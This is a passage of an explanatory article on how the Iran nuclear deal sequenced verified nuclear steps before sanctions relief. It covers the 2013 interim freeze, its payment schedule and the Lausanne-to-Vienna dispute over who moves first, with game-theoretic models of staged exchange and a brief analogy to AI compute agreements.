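# Implementation Day in the Iran nuclear deal: verified nuclear steps before sanctions relief, and what the order could mean for AI compute agreements

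## The 2015 deal and the terms needed to follow it

Iran concluded the nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States, together with the European Union. Diplomats called Iran's partners the E3/EU+3. American writers usually call the six states the P5+1, after the five permanent members of the UN Security Council plus Germany. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment and on a reactor it was building at Arak, and agreed to let inspectors see far more of its nuclear programme. Its partners committed to ending the sanctions they had imposed over that programme.

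Sanctions relief under the JCPOA began on 16 January 2016, six months after the parties concluded the deal, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, reported that Iran had finished a listed set of nuclear steps. The parties named that date Implementation Day.

### What each side wanted

The dispute began in 2002, when the world learned of nuclear facilities that Iran had not disclosed. The United States and its allies used sanctions to press Iran to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council added its own from mid-2006, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026) recounts. US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had run a nuclear weapons programme and halted it in late 2003, but Iran maintains that it never had one.

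On the day of the deal, Iranian President Hassan Rouhani listed Iran's four objectives, according to Press TV's *Iran achieved all long-sought objectives in nuclear talks* (2015). Iran wanted to continue its nuclear activities and to have the sanctions lifted, the Security Council's sanctions resolutions annulled, and its file removed from the Council. Rouhani presented the result to Iranians as a purchase, saying that negotiation "means money that is given and a house that is purchased" and that Iran had not gone to the talks for charity, according to the translation in Iran Watch's *Iranian President Rouhani Addresses Nation on Conclusion of Nuclear Talks* (2015).

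In an address transcribed in the United States Institute of Peace's *The Final Deal*, President Barack Obama told Americans that the deal cut off every pathway to a nuclear weapon and that it was "not built on trust; it is built on verification". He also argued that other countries would not keep up sanctions until Iran dismantled everything, so refusing the deal would leave Iran without limits and make war more likely.

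These aims were compatible because the two sides valued different things. Both could claim victory if Iran kept an enrichment industry but stayed a long way from a bomb. Iranian leaders had long argued that the right to peaceful nuclear energy recognised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers enrichment, while Western officials answered that the treaty grants no specific right to enrich. The negotiators left this dispute unresolved and bargained over practical limits, as the Arms Control Association's *Section 3: Understanding the JCPOA* explains. The deal's text, which USIP hosts as the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), describes even Iran's obligations as "voluntary measures".

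### Enrichment, breakout time and the Arak reactor

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enriching uranium means raising that share. A plant first turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin at high speed. Uranium-238 is about 1% heavier than U-235, so it drifts towards the wall, and the centrifuge draws off a stream slightly richer in U-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them into cascades, in which each stage passes its product to the next (Department of Energy, *Uranium Enrichment, Explained*, 2025).

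Most power reactors burn fuel with 3 to 5% U-235, some research reactors use 20%, and weapons typically need about 90%. The same centrifuges can make all of it. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*, the nuclear security specialist Sébastien Philippe explains that the early stages take the most work because so much uranium-238 has to come out. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them U-235, and loses none of the seven, it must remove about 809 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.67%, the ceiling in the JCPOA. It must remove another 156 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to reach 90%. Real plants do lose some U-235, and effort does not follow the atom count exactly, but a stock of ordinary reactor fuel material has already been through much of the enrichment work that a bomb requires.

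Negotiators measured how close Iran was to a bomb by its breakout time, which is the time it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, roughly 25 kilograms by the Arms Control Association's figure. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a state has, how good they are, how much enriched uranium it holds, and how far that uranium is already enriched. Limiting one of these does little if the others are unrestricted, so the JCPOA limited all of them. In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, of which about 10,200 were enriching. The deal allowed 5,060 to keep enriching, all of them basic IR-1 models at the Natanz plant. Another 1,044 could stay at the underground Fordow site, where Iran could keep no uranium. Iran could stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%. The Arms Control Association estimates that this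 amount, if enriched further, would yield about a quarter of what one weapon needs.

Together these limits were supposed to move breakout time from two or three months to at least twelve. In January 2019, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran's compliance had stretched the period from "a few months to about one year", the Arms Control Association (2021) reported. Jon Wolfsthal, an official on Obama's National Security Council, said the year was meant to leave enough time for an international response, according to the April 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*. The same paper quotes a State Department official who found the figure helpful in "explaining the deal and selling it politically".

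Breakout time is an incomplete measure of danger. It covers only the time needed to produce the material, not the work of turning uranium into a working device, which US agencies in 2015 thought would take about a year and could run in parallel. It also assumes that Iran would use plants it had declared. According to the October 2026 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the US government thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant. Breakout time was useful for bargaining over known centrifuges but told negotiators little about unknown ones, so the inspection terms mattered as much as the centrifuge count.

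The reactor at Arak offered a second route to a bomb, through plutonium. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, without enrichment. In such a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs nearly all the spare neutrons and becomes uranium-239, which soon decays into plutonium-239, a bomb material. The Arms Control Association's *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor* gives this as the reason natural-uranium reactors suit plutonium production so well. Israel, India and Pakistan all chose heavy-water reactors for their weapons programmes, according to USIP's *Iran Fact File*. Iran said Arak was for research and for producing medical and industrial isotopes.

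If Iran had completed the Arak reactor to its original 40-megawatt design, the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for about two bombs a year, though Iran had no plant for separating the plutonium from the spent fuel. Under the JCPOA, Iran kept the site but agreed to remove the reactor's core vessel, the calandria, and fill its openings with concrete. It would then rebuild the reactor with outside help to run at no more than half the original power, on fuel enriched to 3.67%. The Arms Control Association estimated that the new design would produce about one kilogram of plutonium a year, so producing enough for one bomb would take more than four years. Iran also promised to send the spent fuel abroad for as long as the reactor ran.

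### The sanctions on the other side of the bargain

Iran faced different kinds of sanctions from the UN, the EU and the United States. The Security Council's measures required every UN member to block certain trade with Iran and to act against people and companies on a UN list. EU sanctions bound European firms. They stopped purchases of Iranian oil and gas, restricted banking and insurance, and cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange payments across borders.

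The United States had two kinds of sanctions on Iran. Primary sanctions apply to US persons and banned almost all trade with Iran. Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners who do business there. According to a law firm's client alert, *Iran Deal Opens Opportunities With Significant Risks*, a foreign company could do business in US financial markets or with Iran, but not both. This threat affected banks and oil buyers that were not bound by US law, which is a large part of why the sanctions hurt.

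The JCPOA dealt mainly with secondary sanctions. On Implementation Day the United States lifted its nuclear-related secondary sanctions on banking, oil, shipping, insurance, cars and precious metals, and removed more than 400 names from its blacklists. The domestic embargo stayed in place, according to the US Treasury sanctions office's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016). It had narrow exceptions for airliners, the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and imports of Iranian carpets and food. More than 200 Iran-linked names remained blacklisted, and foreigners who dealt with them still faced penalties. The deal did not cover sanctions over terrorism, human rights or missiles.

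The deal therefore ended sanctions less completely than the speeches suggested. According to Iran Watch's summary of his address, Rouhani said all financial and weapons sanctions would be lifted, but the UN arms embargo was to run for up to five more years and the UN missile restrictions for up to eight (Chin and Lincy, 2017, *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*). The EU and the United States also held back a second round of relief for up to eight years after the deal took effect.

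### Relief after verification

The first exchange was formally simultaneous, but Iran did its physical work before the sanctions relief took effect. The USIP text defines Implementation Day as the date on which the EU and the United States act "simultaneously with the IAEA report verifying implementation by Iran" of the listed measures, with the UN resolutions ending at the same moment. According to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, between October 2015 and January 2016 Iran shipped out 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium, removed two-thirds of its centrifuges and disabled the Arak calandria. Over the same months its partners prepared legal documents. The State Department signed waivers in October that would take effect only after the Secretary of State confirmed that the IAEA had verified Iran's steps.

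The 2015 deal had a gate, which is a condition that somebody must verify before a benefit is released. It was also front-loaded, meaning that one side carries out its main obligations before it receives the main benefit. Obama said on the day the deal was announced that "Iran must complete key nuclear steps before it begins to receive new sanctions relief." The relief was "new" because Iran was already receiving some under an earlier arrangement.

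That arrangement was the interim agreement of November 2013, the Joint Plan of Action. The JCPOA followed in July 2015 and brought its first sanctions relief in January 2016. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed US sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day conflict, and UN sanctions returned the same year, according to The Straits Times' *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026), which calls the deal "effectively dead". A wider war began on 28 February 2026 with joint US and Israeli attacks. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April and a US-Iranian memorandum on ending the war to 18 June, but the memorandum collapsed in July when fighting resumed.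 In mid-November Iran was still keeping IAEA inspectors out of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### The questions a designer has to answer

Negotiators of an exchange like this have to start before the main deal exists. They need to decide what will keep the situation from getting worse during the talks, and what that pause is worth to each side. One side then has to move first, and the negotiators must find a reason for it to accept the risk. Lawyers have to write down the order of steps so that the benefit follows the inspectors' report without a new political fight. The negotiators also have to settle which steps must come before the benefit and which can wait, who checks them, and how sure the checker must be.

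A state may also have to account for past weapons work before others trust its present declarations, and it may never do so fully. The side that moved first will want to know whether sanctions relief has reached its banks and traders or has only changed the law. Another open question is what would stop either side from reversing its steps once both have performed.

The same questions arise for agreements on AI chips, in which a government might limit or open up its compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) in return for something it values. The JCPOA's parties stated in the deal that it set no precedent for any other state, so its lessons apply to compute only by analogy. A compute agreement would need to settle for itself which first steps outsiders could verify, what benefits should follow, and how soon.

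## The 2013 interim agreement, a freeze in exchange for limited relief

Talks on a final deal were likely to take many months, and Iran could have kept expanding its programme throughout. It had thousands of idle centrifuges, an unfinished reactor at Arak, and a growing stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%. The White House's *First Step Understandings Regarding the Islamic Republic of Iran's Nuclear Program* acknowledged the worry that Iran would use negotiations to buy time. The White House could offer sanctions relief in exchange for a pause, but sanctions were also its main means of pressure, and too much relief early would give Iran less reason to accept a final deal.

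Iran and the E3/EU+3 concluded the interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action (JPOA), in Geneva on 24 November 2013. The *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) set a six-month term, renewable by mutual consent, and the parties aimed to start carrying out a final deal within a year. Experts settled the technical details on 12 January 2014, and the freeze took effect on 20 January.

### What Iran agreed to stop

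Iran's uranium enriched to nearly 20% was the most urgent concern because it was the closest to weapon-grade. Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5% and to disconnect the linked cascades it had used to reach the higher level. When the freeze began, it held 209.1 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 20%. It agreed to dilute half of this to 5% or less within three months and convert the rest to oxide within six. Centrifuges can't enrich oxide because they need uranium in gas form. Iran could use the oxide to make fuel for its research reactor in Tehran, but it agreed not to build a line to convert it back into gas.

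Iran could keep enriching uranium to up to 5% with the centrifuges already doing so, and could replace broken ones with the same model. It could not install more or start up the idle ones, which made up about half of the centrifuges at Natanz and three-quarters of those at Fordow. It could make new centrifuges only as replacements, so that it would not finish the six months with a store of them. Iran also promised to convert newly made gas enriched to up to 5% into oxide once it had finished a plant for the purpose, which would leave its stock of that gas no larger at the end of the six months than at the beginning.

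Iran agreed not to start the reactor at Arak, install its remaining components, bring fuel or heavy water to the site, or make or test more fuel. It also agreed not to build a plant for separating plutonium.

Research was harder to settle because Iran's test centrifuges at Natanz were already enriching small amounts of uranium above 5%. Operators blended the product back into depleted uranium, so no stockpile enriched above 5% built up, and the negotiators let this continue. Gary Samore, a former White House arms control official, wrote in the Belfer Center's *All in the timing* (2014) that this let both sides claim victory on whether research would involve enrichment above 5%.

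The agreement let inspectors visit Natanz and Fordow every day instead of every few weeks, and Arak at least monthly instead of once every three months or longer. Iran also gave them long-sought design information on Arak and, for the first time, managed access (visits under agreed conditions) to its centrifuge workshops and its uranium mines and mills. Samore expected the limit on centrifuge production to be among the hardest terms to verify, since Iran might have undeclared workshops or stocks of rotors.

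### The relief and its payment schedule

In return, the United States and the EU suspended sanctions on Iran's petrochemical exports and its trade in gold and other precious metals. The United States also suspended sanctions on the Iranian car industry. The White House valued these suspensions at about $1.5 billion over six months. Iran could also draw $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue from restricted accounts abroad, and have another $400 million sent to foreign universities for Iranian students' tuition. Smaller relief measures included licences for aircraft safety parts and a payment channel for food and medicine. The partners promised no new nuclear-related sanctions during the term, although the US administration could not make that promise for Congress.

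The White House valued the whole relief package at about $7 billion in November 2013 and at $6 to $7 billion in January 2014. Iran still could not use most of its roughly $100 billion in foreign holdings. Its six remaining oil customers could keep buying up to about a million barrels a day. The White House estimated that oil sanctions would cost Iran about $30 billion over the six months. It also expected nearly $15 billion of new oil revenue to go into the restricted accounts, so the blocked balance would grow even as Iran received the instalments.

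Iran's oil money was held in foreign banks, and the US government controlled its release. According to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Extension of Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2014), a bank that released restricted funds risked US sanctions unless it had first received written notice that the release was allowed. Washington could therefore stop the next payment by withholding the notice.

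The White House published the dates and amounts of the payments, and USIP's Iran Primer (2014) reprinted them. Every payment depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments, and three had a further condition.

| Date in 2014 | Amount | Further condition for the IAEA to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | None |
| 1 March | $450 million | Iran has completed half of the required dilution |
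| 7 March | $550 million | None |
| 10 April | $550 million | None |
| 15 April | $450 million | Iran has completed all of the required dilution |
| 14 May | $550 million | None |
| 17 June | $550 million | None |
| 20 July | $550 million | Iran has fulfilled all of its commitments |
| Total | $4.2 billion | |

The eight payments add up to the reported $4.2 billion. The two that depended on dilution came to $900 million, about a fifth of the total.

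Samore explained the schedule by how easily each side could undo its steps. Iran halted cascades and its partners suspended sanctions on the first day, because both steps could be reversed within days. They spread dilution and cash payments over six months, because Iran could not quickly undo the dilution and its partners could not take back the cash. Spreading these steps out let either side stop partway without having given up everything it had to offer, which is the general argument for trading in small rounds. The White House called the relief "limited, temporary, targeted, and reversible", but the $4.2 billion was not reversible once Iran had received it.

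### Monthly reports and the uranium stock

On 20 January 2014, the parties followed the same order they would use two years later on Implementation Day. According to Iran Watch's *Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action* (2014), the IAEA reported that morning on Iran's first steps, the United States and the EU reviewed the report and judged that Iran had done what it promised, and relief began the same day.

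After that the IAEA reported about once a month, 23 times in all by January 2016. The reports were short and updated the quantities for almost the same list of items, so readers could compare one month with the next. The IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014) for March recorded that Iran had diluted 74.6 kilograms of its 20% gas and fed 31.7 kilograms into conversion. By 14 April Iran had diluted 104.56 kilograms, the half of its stockpile it had agreed to dilute. The next day Japan paid the $450 million that depended on this step, according to Dahl's *Iran Cuts Sensitive Nuclear Stockpile; Key Plant Delayed* (2014). Iran had by then received $2.55 billion, which matches the first five scheduled payments. On 20 July the IAEA confirmed that Iran had diluted or converted all 209.1 kilograms, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014).

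The monitoring cost little compared with the sums at stake. The IAEA spent €15.2 million on monitoring and on preparations for the final deal, according to its *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). Its regular budget covered €1 million, and 31 member states contributed the rest.

Iran did less well with its low-enriched uranium. It had said the conversion plant would open in December 2013 but did not finish building it until May 2014. Meanwhile, production continued and diluting the 20% material created more low-enriched uranium, so the stock of gas rose from about 7,600 kilograms in January to 8,475 in May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action* (2014). This did not breach the agreement, because the limit applied only at the end of the term.

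The same problem returned in 2015. About a month before the 30 June deadline, the Institute for Science and International Security (2015), a Washington research group, calculated that Iran was 1,106 kilograms behind on feeding new gas into the plant. Iran then fed in nearly 1,600 kilograms within weeks. It ended June with 7,537 kilograms of gas, under a ceiling of about 7,650.

But Albright, Kelleher-Vergantini and Stricker (2015), in *Iran's Newly Produced Low Enriched Uranium Hexafluoride*, calculated that only 9% of the new gas had become finished uranium dioxide, while the rest remained inside the plant in intermediate forms. They accused the United States of loosening the requirement once it became clear that Iran could not meet it, and called this a poor precedent for a final deal. In response, a senior US official told Reuters, in remarks the Financial Tribune carried, that Iran had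 met both of its duties, which were to finish with the same amount of gas it started with and to convert any excess into "an oxide form".

The wording allowed both readings. Iran had agreed to "convert to oxide" its new gas on the plant's declared schedule, but the parties had not specified when a kilogram counted as converted. Iran did largely finish the conversion. By 16 January 2016 the plant had produced 2,676 kilograms of uranium as dioxide, according to the IAEA's final report on the interim deal, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016). That is roughly nine-tenths of what Iran had fed in. The delay did little harm, but the complaint about the loose standard was fair, and a clearer definition of "converted" would have prevented the argument.

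In the same final report, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had not enriched above 5% at any declared facility since January 2014, had made no further advances at Natanz, Fordow or Arak, and had continued to give inspectors daily access. The enrichment finding covered only declared facilities, so it did not rule out activity at sites the IAEA did not know about.

### Extensions until Implementation Day

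The negotiators missed their first deadline in July 2014 and extended the JPOA to 24 November. Iran received another $2.8 billion, four months at the original rate of $700 million a month. According to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), Iran agreed as part of the extension to make 25 kilograms of its 20% oxide into reactor fuel, which would be even harder to turn back into bomb material. It also agreed to turn at least three tonnes of very slightly enriched uranium back into natural uranium, and the IAEA later confirmed that it had converted about 4.1 tonnes.

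In November they extended it again, for seven months, to 30 June 2015. The rate stayed the same, so this extension provided $4.9 billion, in ten payments of $490 million. The three sums add up to $11.9 billion, which matches the total that Mark Dubowitz (2016), a prominent critic of both deals, later gave Congress.

Iran seems to have received the payments a little after they were released. A State Department official's schedule, reported by the Washington Free Beacon, listed six of the ten payments for release by the end of March 2015, but Rajabova writes in *Tehran gets new tranche of frozen assets* that Iran's central bank announced only the fifth on 31 March.

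As the last talks overran, the parties extended the interim agreement by seven days, then three, then three more. They concluded the final deal on 14 July 2015 and kept the freeze and the limited relief in force until Implementation Day, while Iran prepared. In OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Continuation of Certain Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2015), the Treasury promised further instalments of "an agreed amount" but gave no figure. At the earlier rate, these instalments would have totalled about $4.5 billion by January 2016. On 19 January 2016 the parties wrote to the IAEA that the JPOA was no longer in effect.

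### The critics' charges

Critics in Washington thought the partners had given Iran too much relief for too little in return. Robert Menendez, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, supported the diplomacy but argued at a committee hearing (*Negotiations on Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2014) that the United States should ease pressure only for concessions that set Iran's programme back by a year or more, "not by a month or two". In testimony to the same committee that year, Dubowitz quoted President Obama's statement that "it's not going to be hard for us to turn the dials back" and challenged the administration's confidence that its sanctions structure would survive the first relief.

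The main sanctions held. In March 2015 Iran was still exporting only about a million barrels of oil a day, 60% less than in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). Rosenberg, in *Removing the Barriers*, a policy brief from the interim period, found that virtually all international banks and businesses avoided even dealings that sanctions allowed. Iran had trouble withdrawing the money it was owed, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Uskowi on Iran (2014), and its foreign minister publicly questioned whether the West would keep its commitments.

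Dubowitz's 2016 argument that relief from the two deals had helped Iran avoid a severe economic crisis is better supported. The Congressional Research Service (2016) found that Iran's economy shrank by 9% in the two years to March 2014 and then stabilised, and it credited the modest interim relief. The partners kept their sanctions in place, but those sanctions hurt Iran less than before. Nobody can show whether another year of recession would have won better terms. The White House thought it was riskier not to take a first step. It argued that Iran would then have persuaded other countries that Washington was not serious about diplomacy, and that they would have stopped enforcing sanctions.

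Critics also charged that the partners had conceded enrichment before the real bargaining began. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, yet the parties wrote in Geneva that a final deal would involve "a mutually defined enrichment programme". This was not formally binding, because the parties also wrote that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", but the partners never took the concession back. Iran resumed enrichment at Natanz under the final deal on 23 January 2016, a week after Implementation Day. The critics had read the text correctly, but they had a weaker answer to how the partners could have got a freeze without the concession, since continued nuclear activity was one of Iran's main objectives in the talks.

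Some also feared that a renewable pause would become permanent. The White House said in 2013 that the first step was not "an acceptable end state", but the six-month agreement lasted almost two years. Its terms still gave both sides reasons to reach a final deal. Iran drew $700 million a month from its restricted accounts, a rate that did not rise with time, while oil sanctions cost it about $5 billion a month by the White House's 2013 estimate. The other parties had stopped Iran's nuclear programme from growing, but they needed a final deal to lengthen its breakout time to a year.

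## Deciding who moves first

Both sides wanted a final deal, but each preferred that the other act first. The E3/EU+3 could lift sanctions when the parties signed, before Iran had done anything (the US-Iranian memorandum of June 2026 put relief first). They could lift them in instalments matched to nuclear steps, as they had released cash under the interim agreement. Or they could wait until inspectors had verified a full set of steps and then lift most of the sanctions at once. The parties agreed on this last option after a public argument from April to July 2015.

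### The case for each order

Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, demanded that economic, financial and banking sanctions end on the day the deal was signed, though he accepted that others could go "gradually by a reasonable timetable", according to tweets collected by The Iran Primer (2015). In a speech on 23 June 2015, he rejected any sequence in which sanctions ended only after Iran had acted and the IAEA had verified it. He said the agency had "repeatedly proved that it is not an independent and fair body", according to ISNA's *Fair nuclear deal must serve Iran interests* (2015). He also said that Washington had ignored earlier promises made through a regional intermediary. This second argument was stronger because it held even if the IAEA was perfectly fair. Once Iran had dismantled equipment, it would have less to bargain with if Washington found a reason to delay. But relief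 at signature would have put the same risk on the other side, since Iran's negotiating partners would have given up their pressure while its centrifuges were still in place.

At first, US and European officials told reporters that they would phase out the oil and banking sanctions over several years to keep their leverage, according to Middle East Eye's *Iran won upfront sanctions relief, but with potential snags*. Iran would have had something to lose throughout that time. Iran's negotiators asked for some sanctions to end each time Iran completed a commitment, which would have meant that Iran was never more than one commitment ahead of its partners.

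The block suited Washington because its main goal was a breakout time of at least a year, which required Iran to take several steps together. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Iran Framework Agreement* (2015), one official said relief had to be proportionate, reversible, and given "only upon verified steps". Another said the Iranians could work "as fast as they want", because faster work would lengthen the breakout time sooner. The Arms Control Association's *The Lausanne Framework and a Final Nuclear Deal with Iran* (2015) predicted that the first relief would come once breakout time passed 12 months. The block also suited Iran, which could set its own pace. A source close to Iran's negotiators told Middle East Eye that the country could finish the enrichment and Arak work within months.

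### From Lausanne to Vienna

The parties announced a framework in Lausanne, Switzerland, on 2 April 2015 but did not release a full agreed text. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, and the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, read a short joint statement. The statement, as quoted in Tasnim's *Lausanne Statement Basis of Final Nuclear Deal*, committed the EU to "terminate the implementation" of its nuclear-related economic sanctions and the United States to "cease the application" of its secondary ones. The relief was to come at the same time as Iran's key nuclear steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal*.

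The White House published a much longer account the same day, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. It stated that US and EU sanctions would be "suspended after the IAEA has verified" all of Iran's key steps, and that the United States would keep the legal structure of its sanctions for much of the deal. The two documents therefore differed on whether sanctions would end or only pause, and only the American one clearly required Iran to act first. President Obama added to the confusion by saying that relief "will be phased as Iran takes steps" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015), which sounded as if relief would come in instalments.

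Hibbs (2015), a nuclear policy analyst, immediately warned that the American fact sheet "may or may not precisely represent Iranian understandings". Zarif complained on Twitter about "spin", quoted the promise to cease applying the sanctions, and asked, "Is this gradual?" His deputy, Abbas Araghchi, said all the sanctions would end on the first day of implementation, according to Tasnim's *Iran Rejects US Claims on 'Suspension' of Sanctions after Final Nuclear Deal*. The negotiators had partly expected such disagreement. According to a New York Times report relayed by EA WorldView (2015), Iran had not wanted to publish a list of agreed points, so the negotiators had arranged for each side to issue its own, provided the two lists did not directly contradict each other.

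Zarif soon accepted most of the sequence the Americans wanted. On 4 April he told state television that signing and implementation would fall on different days, and that the United States would have to lift its sanctions on the day the IAEA confirmed Iran's steps. He mainly disputed how far apart the two days would be. The State Department had said six months, and he thought it could be six weeks. EA WorldView noted that he still spoke as if the UN sanctions would end as soon as the parties reached an agreement.

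Five days later Khamenei said that all sanctions should end on the day of the agreement, "not six months or one year later", according to Uskowi on Iran (2015). The same day, President Rouhani asked for relief on the day of implementation, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Rohani says sanctions must be lifted on day nuclear deal is implemented* (2015). Only Rouhani's wording allowed verification to come first, though listeners could easily have missed the difference.

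The Americans had reason to leave such wording alone. At a press conference on 17 April, a reporter asked Obama whether he would insist on phasing out sanctions. Obama declined to say, replying that negotiators sometimes had to "find formulas" that met their own main concerns and gave the other side something it could present at home (Iran Watch, *President Obama's Remarks on Nuclear Talks in Joint Press Conference*, 2015). His main concern was being able to reimpose sanctions easily. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Schelling, had recommended much the same tactic, in which a negotiator helps an opponent who is ready to concede by showing that the concession fits the opponent's earlier position.

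Khamenei's June speech then seemed to reopen the question, and Al-Monitor (2015) reported that many journalists read it as undercutting his own negotiators. But according to MEED's *Stopping Iranian nuclear research for 10-12 years is "not acceptable", says Khamenei*, a bill in Iran's parliament that month demanded that sanctions end on the day the deal took effect. That wording again left room for a gap after signature. On 4 July Araghchi gave a practical reason for the gap. "What we need to do takes some months," he said in an interview reported by Radio Zamaneh, and the other side needed time too, so the difficulty was synchronising the two.

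The final text made sanctions relief formally simultaneous with Iran's verified nuclear steps. Iran's partners took the first legal steps, but Iran took the first physical ones. On 20 July the Security Council voted to end its earlier sanctions from Implementation Day, as Lawfare recounts. On Adoption Day, 90 days later, the EU was to adopt a regulation that would take effect alongside the American waivers, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2015). Iran had given up relief at signature and agreed to let the IAEA judge whether it had completed its steps, while its partners had given up their plan to phase out the oil and banking sanctions over years.

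### The first mover's risk

Schelling wrote that a bargain needs a promise whenever one party's final action is outside the other's control. Iran faced this problem because, once it had shipped out its uranium, other governments would decide whether to lift the sanctions.

How much a state must trust its partner before moving first depends on what it gives up and what it expects in return. Suppose it gives up something worth C, and its partner then delivers a benefit worth B with probability p. The state's expected gain is pB − C, so it should go first only if pB is greater than C. If C is 40 and B is 100, both invented numbers, the state needs to think that delivery is more than 40% likely. At 60% it expects to gain 20, and at 30% it expects to lose 10.

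The exchange can also be split into n equal rounds. The state gives up C/n, waits for B/n, and continues only if the benefit arrives. If the other side cheats once, the state loses C/n, which is 4 instead of 40 when there are ten rounds. Schelling gave the example of two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to cheat, and fear of this may stop either from paying. If they divide the money into small consecutive contributions, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small amount.

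Dividing the exchange into rounds helps because the state can stop after a betrayal, and because a partner who cheats early loses the later rounds. Smaller stakes alone do not make a losing exchange worthwhile. If the partner had a 30% chance of performing in each round, the state would give up 4 every time for an expected return of 3. Suppose instead that the partner is either reliable throughout or certain to cheat at the first chance, and that the state thinks the partner is reliable with probability p. The state's expected gain is then p(B − C) − (1 − p)C/n. The table uses the same invented numbers.

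| | One exchange | Ten equal rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Result with a reliable partner | +60 | +60 |
| Result with a partner who cheats at once | −40 | −4 |
| Expected result if p is 30% | −10 | +15.2 |
| Lowest p at which the state breaks even | 40% | 6.25% |

A more patient cheat might perform for nine rounds and default in the tenth, but even then the state would have paid 40 and received 90.

### Where smaller rounds stop helping

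The model assumes that a tenth of the work is worth a tenth of the benefit, but half of Iran's nuclear steps would have provided much less than half the safety. Sanctions relief was also hard to divide. According to Middle East Eye, Iranians complained that the mere threat of renewed sanctions frightened off banks and businesses. A bank that feared US penalties would probably not have come back for a tenth of the relief.

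Splitting an exchange into rounds can also fail when both sides know which round is the last. If there are ten rounds, the partner has nothing more to gain by performing in the tenth, so a state that foresees this will not move first in that round. The ninth round then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the exchange never starts. Concern for reputation, other business between the parties, or an exchange with no fixed end can prevent this.

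Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied an exchange with no fixed end between two parties who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. They gave disarmament as an example, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. If one party cheats, the other can't take back what it has already given and can only withhold its next increase. Jumping straight to full cooperation would leave neither party anything to withhold, so they can't start there.

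In one of the paper's worked examples, full cooperation is 1 and each of the two parties values a payoff in the next period at 80% of the same payoff now. The best path they can sustain starts at 0.4. By the paper's equation, it rises to 0.5 in the second period and about 0.56 in the third, and it approaches 0.8 without reaching it. Another joint step brings almost no extra gain near full cooperation, but a party that cheats still avoids the whole burden of its own step. The limit moves closer to full cooperation as the parties become more patient.

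On this reasoning, the JCPOA looks risky for Iran, because it required a large first move, including some steps Iran could not easily undo. The parties reduced the problem by leaving some obligations on each side until after Implementation Day. The second round of relief was still to come, and Iran had years of limits still to honour, so both sides had something to withhold.

The risk also depends on whether each side can undo its move. In the earlier example of a single exchange, if the state could recover 25 of its invented cost of 40 after a betrayal, it would lose only 15, and the break-even probability would fall from 40% to 20%. But if the state could recover none of its costs and its partner were sure to withdraw the benefit halfway through, the state would collect 50 instead of 100, and it would need to be 80% sure of getting that 50 to break even. Iran could reinstall stored centrifuges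 but could not get back uranium it had sent abroad, and its partners could reverse all of their relief except the cash.

Schelling suggested that when moving first would invite cheating, one party can bind itself so that the other can safely move first. The partners tried to do this with their legal acts of July and October 2015, though a government can revoke its own waivers more easily than Schelling's solution allows.

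### Why Iran accepted the order

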